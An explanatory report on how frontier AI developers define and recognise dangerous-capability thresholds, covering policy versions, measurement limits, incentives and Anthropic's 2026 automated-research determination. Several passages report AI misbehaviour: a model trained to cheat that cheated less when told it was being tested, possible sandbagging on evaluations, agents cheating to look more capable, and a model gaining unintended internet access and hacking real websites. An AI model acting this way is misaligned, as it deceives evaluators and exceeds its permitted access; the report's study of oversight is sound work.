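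A company can also keep a threshold but reduce the safeguards it triggers. OpenAI may do this if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can already do. Anthropic needs approval from both its board and the Trust when an argument of this kind plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

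### One ability, three thresholds

Each of the three frameworks has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the definitions differ widely. Anthropic considers its threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. To meet the second test, the company must observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

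Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed has to bring growth of about 81 times, not 18. Anthropic notes that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

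OpenAI's Critical threshold is met when an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator. A company that relies on it has to wait months after the acceleration begins before it can say the threshold has been crossed.

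One of Google DeepMind's thresholds applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The framework gives no figure for "substantially". If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's speed test. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold. Of the three companies' acceleration tests, only Anthropic's explicitly covers acceleration that the company only expects, and Anthropic relied on this when it declared the threshold met in November 2026.

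### When Anthropic's review duties start

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a special analysis if it has a model in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. The requirement covers sabotage by the model itself, which the policy calls high-stakes misalignment, and automated research. The analysis is due within 30 days "of determining" that the model poses such a risk, so the 30 days begin when the company reaches that conclusion rather than when internal use begins.

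Suppose such a model goes into internal use on 1 March. If Anthropic reaches its conclusion on 10 March, the analysis is due on 9 April. If it reaches the same conclusion on 1 September, the analysis is due on 1 October. Anthropic can meet its deadline in both cases, but the public may wait almost six months longer in the second.

Full external review has a similar weakness. It becomes mandatory only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, but the review is still not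 mandatory unless Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.

Once Anthropic has reached that conclusion, the process moves fairly quickly. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days and to set out any disagreement with the report's main claims. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can have no financial interest in Anthropic.

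The rule is circular because if Anthropic wrongly concludes that its models are still below the threshold, the rule does not require it to hire the reviewers who might point out the mistake. If Anthropic reaches the right conclusion six months late, the mandatory review also comes late. The reviewers can then criticise the delay, the company's safeguards and its estimate of the remaining risk, but they can no longer shorten the delay.

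Other parts of the policy partly make up for this. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports whether or not it has determined that a model is highly capable, and each report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The company must therefore take a position at least every six months, though it can repeat a mistaken one. The reports must cover an unreleased model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. But any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition automatically, and employees can observe that use without interpreting test results.

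Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of all or part of a risk report at any time. This is the most direct remedy for the circularity, because the Trust doesn't have to wait for the company to conclude anything about a model. But the trustees need to know enough to ask, and under the policy they rely on regular briefings from the company about its models and test results.

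Anthropic gives each risk report without redactions to at least 200 employees, and a version with few redactions to all staff with regular clearance. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. An employee who thinks a determination is overdue therefore has the evidence and a way to report it, but cannot force a decision. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. The reviewers check procedure, not substance, so they could confirm that the company published an analysis within 30 days of a determination without assessing whether the determination should have come sooner.

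In practice, outside review can come earlier than the mandatory rule requires, as METR's review of the August 2026 risk report did.

### Acting before the capability is confirmed

A company can avoid much of the determination delay by applying safeguards while it is still unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic carried out full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computation with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of other improvements.

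When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer make a strong case that the model was safely below the company's threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make biological and similar weapons, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include classifiers that block dangerous content and stronger protection for the model's weights. Two months later, OpenAI similarly applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

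In February 2026 the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite more than nine months of effort and a large controlled trial. A rule that required proof before safeguards applied would have left them off all that time. However, the models may never have had the dangerous ability, in which case Anthropic spent money and effort on protection it didn't yet need.

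Anthropic had also just narrowed the standard it was applying as a precaution. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the company activated the safeguards, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that its main concern was large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Whether or not that reasoning is sound, a company can meet a commitment on time partly by changing what it requires.

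In August 2026, OpenAI again acted before making a determination. It paused some internal work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It made the determination on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, at least 24 days after the pause began. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

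The pause covered part of the determination delay, but OpenAI still had to work out what the Critical level required. Its 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified suitable safeguards, which it expected to do before any model came that close to that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that this part was unfinished. Constantin reports that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. If a company doesn't define a safeguard until a model needs it, the time spent defining it becomes part of the activation delay.

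### From firm commitments to recommendations

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes that affect the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extends the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six; adds a threshold for AI research |
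| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds a weapons threshold |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates company plans from industry recommendations; introduces risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Changes how the company judges the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request external review |
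| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again |

The largest change came with version 3.0. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

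Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed the automated-research threshold by dramatically accelerating AI progress required at least enough security to stop state-level thieves. Version 3.4 recommends roughly this level of security for the industry, while Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and regular risk reports. Determining that a model has crossed the threshold still leads to action, but it no longer commits the company to stopping until it has reached a particular level of security.

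Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its test results were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. This ambiguity made it hard for the company to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the security research institute RAND judged the strongest level of protection for model weights to be "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

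The employee who led the rewrite gave another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause on its own, which would have done the company great harm and the public little good. The employee described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. A strict consequence can still lengthen the determination delay, because the people who must decide whether the trigger has been met know that a "yes" would harm the company.

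*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also answers several objections to the change. Some critics want companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible, because vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning when money is at stake. Another worry is that Anthropic, by giving up its commitment first, signals to competitors that they can do the same. Regulators might also doubt that a company means its safety recommendations if it won't follow them unless others do. A further objection is that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing.

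The employee concedes that the new policy does not force companies to produce good risk reports, but expects outsiders to compare the reports and put pressure on companies whose reports are weaker. The employee also doubts that any frontier company would have paused for long because of a voluntary policy, and so thinks little is lost by giving up the promise. Critics can reply that even a promise the company might break gives employees and the public a definite standard to hold it to. Both sides have a point about the lag, because a company may make a determination earlier if the consequence is milder, but that determination then has less effect.

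There is some evidence that Anthropic still acts without a binding commitment. Under the new policy, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it can change. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The policy lists the same measure among the company's plans for the automated-research threshold, so this safeguard was ready before Anthropic declared the threshold met. However, a company chooses goals like this partly because it can achieve them, so early success is weak evidence about the harder safeguards.

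On 30 November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A pause on general release is more limited than a pause on development, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

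Anthropic has kept revising its thresholds. Version 3.4 clarifies that the automated-research threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up the company's work but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of self-reinforcing progress, which it had found difficult to define. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to this threshold and to the one for novel weapons near the beginning. Readers still cannot compare successive determinations directly, because a model that does not meet the new definition might have met the old one.

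### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It argued that the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

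The disagreement comes from a table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards column lists protection against misalignment for any model with High cybersecurity capability that the company uses internally on a large scale, without mentioning autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, as part of a description of how a model might get round OpenAI's own controls.

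The Midas Project's reading follows the column that lists the safeguards. OpenAI's reading limits the safeguards to the danger they are meant to address, which is reasonable if a model without autonomy cannot cause that danger. But under OpenAI's reading, a duty with a fairly clear trigger would not begin until there was evidence of long-range autonomy, which the company doesn't yet know how to measure rigorously. The framework lists long-range autonomy only as a "research category", a group of abilities for which OpenAI says it still needs better threat models or measurements.

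*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI's reading of the wording is right, a model can reach the High level in every category without triggering those safeguards. Only California's attorney general can ask a court to decide between the two readings.

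## Why are capability thresholds recognised late?

People recognise capability thresholds late partly because measurement is weak. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a duty depended on an ability that OpenAI does not yet know how to measure rigorously. The company judging the evidence will also have to pay for the safeguards, so it may want more proof than an outsider would.

### Tests run out of hard tasks

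A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. This happened to MMLU, an exam for language models that covers subjects from astronomy to law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot get much above 93 percent without cheating. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88 and 93 percent, and the differences between them could be noise.

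METR designed a measure that has no maximum score. It hires experienced professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (ln H − ln t)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human expert, and b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when p is 50 percent. H is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out, H measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work by itself.

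METR can estimate an agent's time horizon accurately only if the agent fails many of the longer tasks. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which take people about 30 hours. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

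Harder tasks are expensive to make. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of other work to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks, or 3,200 hours of work, would cost more than $1 million. At METR's minimum rate, those hours would cost only $160,000, so the larger figure assumes much more expensive specialists. Either sum is small for a large frontier developer, so cost better explains saturated tests at a nonprofit than at the companies it evaluates.

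### METR's November 2026 update

METR published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

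At this pace, the new tasks will not stay useful for long either. In April, Lee expected that tasks of up to 160 hours would keep METR's measure useful for at least a couple of years. Going from 12 hours to 160 takes about 3.7 doublings (log₂(160/12)). Those would take about two years at the six or seven months per doubling that Lee assumed, but about 13 months at the newer rate.

The update also covered work that no program can mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. The researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did. Even so, Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared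 the bar on work requiring judgement. The bar may be lower than the standard an evaluation would have to meet for METR's staff to use it. Thresholds for automated research depend on this sort of ability, and a "borderline" rating gives a company reasonable grounds for saying either that a model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

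There are also good reasons not to treat a high test score as proof. OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original, easily checked ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with data from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI met the institute's standard for an employee. An evaluator who saw only the time horizons might have declared too early that a threshold for automated research had been crossed. The time-horizon measure also has known limits, because METR chooses self-contained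 tasks with clear success criteria and its human testers know less about the background than an employee would.

Even on those tasks, the time horizon may be a better measure of how fast AI is progressing than of when a system crosses a threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is log₂(2.3) × 3.6, or about 4.3 months, so if a policy set its threshold at a fixed horizon, honest evaluators could date the crossing that much too early or too late.

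Time horizons are also easy to misread as a scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

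### Abilities that a test doesn't draw out

A model may fail a test because of how the testers ran it. They choose the model's instructions, tools, computing budget and scaffold (the software that lets it take one step after another). If the model would have passed with a different setup, the testers have under-elicited it, and their result is only a lower bound on its ability.

METR first runs a model on a small set of practice tasks to pick a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then makes six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks. METR also cannot test every model. In May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

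An evaluation result describes one setup at one time. A better scaffold or a new way of working can make the same model more capable a month later. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates measures based on how long a single task takes. AI companies can also run their own models on a much larger scale than outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rough estimate by Peter Wildeford that these companies use 10,000 times as much computation. If that is even roughly right, an external evaluator may miss an ability that the developer already uses every day.

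Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to get high scores by any means, including cheating. This version cheated significantly less on a set of coding problems when the instructions presented them as a test for cheating, and it often explained in its reasoning that holding back was the desired behaviour. The same wording made no significant difference before the extra training. Anthropic had deliberately trained the model this way, and the experiment examined its conduct rather than its capabilities.

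A capability threshold might be recognised late if a model deliberately does badly on tests. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also increased METR's confidence in the results (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The first check only works if people or monitors can read the reasoning, and the second relies on the developer. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) found that the most advanced models still relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. Deliberate underperformance therefore probably explains little of the lag so far. The same work found agents cheating to appear more capable than they were, which would cause false alarms rather than missed thresholds.

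### Trends show up late

Some thresholds concern the pace of progress, which nobody can measure from a single model. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The new rate means a doubling every 3.6 months, as in the November update. Yet in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) was still unsure in January whether the pace had changed, and Lee was using the slower rate in April.

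A simple calculation shows why this takes so long. If growth switches from threefold to tenfold a year, then after m months the horizon exceeds the old trend by a factor of

(10/3)^(m/12)

This factor takes almost seven months to reach 2. It takes 17 months to reach 5.5, the ratio between the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and the estimate itself. Evaluators can detect the change sooner by combining several models, because some of the errors cancel out, but then they have to wait for those models to become available.

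In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered these forecasts much too conservative, and in November GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week.

A later change in trend can also undermine a finding that a threshold is still far away. In late 2025, METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* extrapolated from past progress to assess the risks of development over the next six months, assuming no break in the trend. An evaluator who expects time horizons to grow threefold a year when the true rate is tenfold will underestimate them by a factor of 1.8 after six months.

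Outsiders also see mostly public models, which makes thresholds harder for them to recognise. According to Mowshowitz, someone could argue from these models alone that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once unreleased models are included.

### Who pays for a mistake?

Even with perfect agreement about the evidence, people may disagree about when to act on it. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Declaring the threshold met when the model is still below it costs C_false, which includes delay, unnecessary safeguards and lost sales. Failing to declare it when the model is above it costs C_miss, which includes any harm the safeguards would have prevented. The expected cost of declaring is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Declaring is cheaper when

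p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

A developer bears nearly all of the cost of a false alarm (C_false), and its competitors may even gain from the delay. But if criminals use its model to make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the decision.

In an invented example, the probability that a system has crossed a capability threshold starts at 10 percent, and new evidence raises its log-odds by 0.5 a month. A regulator that counts everyone's losses considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, so it acts when the probability reaches 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. The developer counts only its own losses and considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss, so it acts at 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent.

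The log-odds start at ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and rise by 0.5 a month. The regulator acts at 20 percent, where the log-odds are about −1.4, which takes (2.2 − 1.4)/0.5, or about 1.6 months. The developer acts at 90 percent, where they are about +2.2, which takes (2.2 + 2.2)/0.5, or about 8.8 months. They have the same evidence and interpret it in the same way, but act about seven months apart. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models when the developer acts can complete tasks four times as long as the newest models could when the regulator acted.

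| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Probability needed to act | Wait if log-odds rise by 0.5 a month | Wait if log-odds rise by 0.25 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 1.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 4.4 months | 8.8 months |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 8.8 months | 17.6 months |

When tests are half as informative (last column), the gap between the regulator and the developer grows from about 7 months to about 14. Poor measurement therefore delays everyone, but it delays a reluctant decision-maker most, so better tests would help even if nobody's incentives changed.

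A developer can, without being unusually callous, require 90 percent confidence that a capability threshold has been crossed before acknowledging it. Suppose it agrees with the regulator that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm overall. If it expects to bear the whole loss from a false alarm but only about 3 percent of the loss from a miss, a false alarm is about nine times as bad for the developer as a miss.

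The rule leaves out some options, such as applying safeguards temporarily or paying for another test before deciding. If a company can easily remove the safeguards later, a false alarm does less harm, so the company should act sooner. A milder duty has the same effect, which is consistent with the pressure under Anthropic's old policy against finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

### Reasons to declare early

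Companies have sometimes acted on weak evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 without confirming that their models were dangerous, which they would not have done if they had always waited for 90 percent certainty.

Declaring a threshold met can bring benefits of its own. It can reassure staff who might otherwise resign or complain in public, and it can make the company look responsible to customers and governments. It may also advertise the product, since a model too powerful for ordinary safeguards sounds like a model worth paying for. If these benefits are worth B whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, the rule becomes

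p > (C_false − B) / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false declaration costs the developer 9, failing to declare a threshold that has been met costs 1, and declaring brings a benefit of 5 whether or not the threshold has been met. The developer then declares once it is 40 percent confident, after 3.6 months. Without the benefit, it would wait until it was 90 percent confident, which takes 8.8 months. If the benefit is larger than the cost of a false declaration, the developer will declare the threshold met without any evidence.

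Legal liability raises the developer's own cost of a miss. To make the developer in the example act at 20 percent, liability would have to raise that cost from 1 to 36. Current law alone seems unlikely to raise it that much, because California's maximum fines are low and its law allows for reasonable mistakes in statements about risk.

Mowshowitz expects companies to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way, but still wants them to follow their written thresholds even when that is painful, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the threshold shouldn't apply. But a company that can never relax a threshold has a reason to set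 it too loosely.

### Slow measurement or motivated delay?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company doesn't know about a capability or doesn't want to know. One way to tell is to check whether people with no commercial interest were also late to recognise it, and many were. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), professional forecasters who predict rapid AI progress, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speedup METR reported in November was "very unexpected". According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup either. This suggests that the evidence was hard to interpret, but most of these people had not seen the company's internal data. Mowshowitz also argues that they should have been less surprised, since the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up.

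A fairer comparison would give outsiders the same evidence at the same time. METR came close to this in its November assessment of Anthropic. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Genuine uncertainty could therefore explain some delay in that case, though METR's view in the autumn doesn't establish what Anthropic's staff believed in the summer. Dated internal probability estimates would be more direct evidence. If staff put the probability at 80 percent in March and the company made no determination until September, slow measurement would be a weak explanation for the delay.

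A company's spending on tests is also informative, because a developer that would rather not cross a threshold can delay finding out by measuring slowly. It can keep using a saturated test and truthfully report that the results are inconclusive. Investigators could ask when the company learned that its test had saturated, how soon it paid for a harder one, and whether it measured commercially useful abilities more promptly than dangerous ones. They could also check whether it tends to revise thresholds just before a model would cross them.

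According to Mowshowitz, AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its past tests after the break-ins at OpenAI, and then published its findings. Carelessness seems a more likely explanation for the delay than concealment, although a company that expects to gain nothing from looking may also look less carefully.

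A company's rate of false alarms over many decisions would show how much proof it requires before declaring that a threshold has been met. If its probability estimates are accurate and it always makes the declaration as soon as the probability reaches 20 percent, about four in five declarations will be wrong, compared with about one in ten if it waits for 90 percent. A company that has never raised a false alarm is therefore probably acting late by the regulator's standard. Companies have made too few declarations to apply this test yet, and it is often unclear whether an alarm was false, as with Anthropic's precautionary safeguards in 2025.

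## How did Anthropic come to declare its AI research threshold met?

Anthropic's November 2026 determination is one of the few such declarations so far, and probably the best documented. In February, the company rated the risk from automated research as very low. Over the following months, METR examined its evidence several times, and by November Anthropic was telling investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

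Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace the whole research staff, or if the pace of progress is observed or expected to double. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to meeting the first condition. Anthropic based its declaration on the second. In the policy's example, a doubled pace means that effective scale grows about 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

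The same example also shows how much faster the research itself must go. Computation and algorithms each contribute a factor of three in a normal year. If computation keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 81/3 = 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the required speedup in algorithms at about 2.5 to 3 times.

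Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. Tripling progress without extra computation would then take nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. That figure is very uncertain, but by November Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold.

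### The February report and METR's criticism

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Anthropic's own tests had nearly stopped being useful. Opus 4.6 saturated or nearly saturated most of one internal set of AI research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the cutoff of 0.6. Below that cutoff, Anthropic was willing to rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher.

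The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, given better tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none thought it would. Staff found that the model lacked "taste" and could not manage week-long ambiguous tasks on its own. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, a doubling that is far short of Cotra's tenfold.

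Anthropic also checked whether the pace of progress had changed. It estimated, with low confidence, that exponential progress had been "relatively steady" over the previous year or so. METR later estimated that growth had been faster since October 2025, so the acceleration may have been under way for about four months when Anthropic reported steady progress.

METR reviewed this part of the report in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response, about 6 percent of the sample of 16, as negative. METR recommended better surveys and more leading indicators, which change before benchmark trends do.

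METR also raised a more basic objection to Anthropic's argument that its model could not fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, and Anthropic met its threshold in November through such a speedup.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had considered only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Outsiders would have had trouble repeating this assessment because Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, as METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had seen some of that evidence only through other work with the company.

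### The August report: less than a factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report, published by 14 August, covered its models as of 15 July. The company had last revised the automated-research threshold on 8 July, a week before that cutoff.

One of the models covered, "Model 2", was stronger than anything Anthropic had released, and the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems. The company believed this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

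This time Anthropic cited leading indicators. Zinner reports that they pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post on the misalignment part of the report, notes that Anthropic's data showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, although the company found no doubling. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, and believed that its models had become a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

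METR read the private version, which contained more precise figures, and calculated that they implied a factor of 1.97. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" is therefore literally correct, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

The 0.03 shortfall is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. A company that treats 2 as a sharp boundary can report that it is below the threshold even when its evidence barely indicates which side it is on.

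### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as two and a half full-time equivalents, so the investigation took roughly half a person-year. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems.

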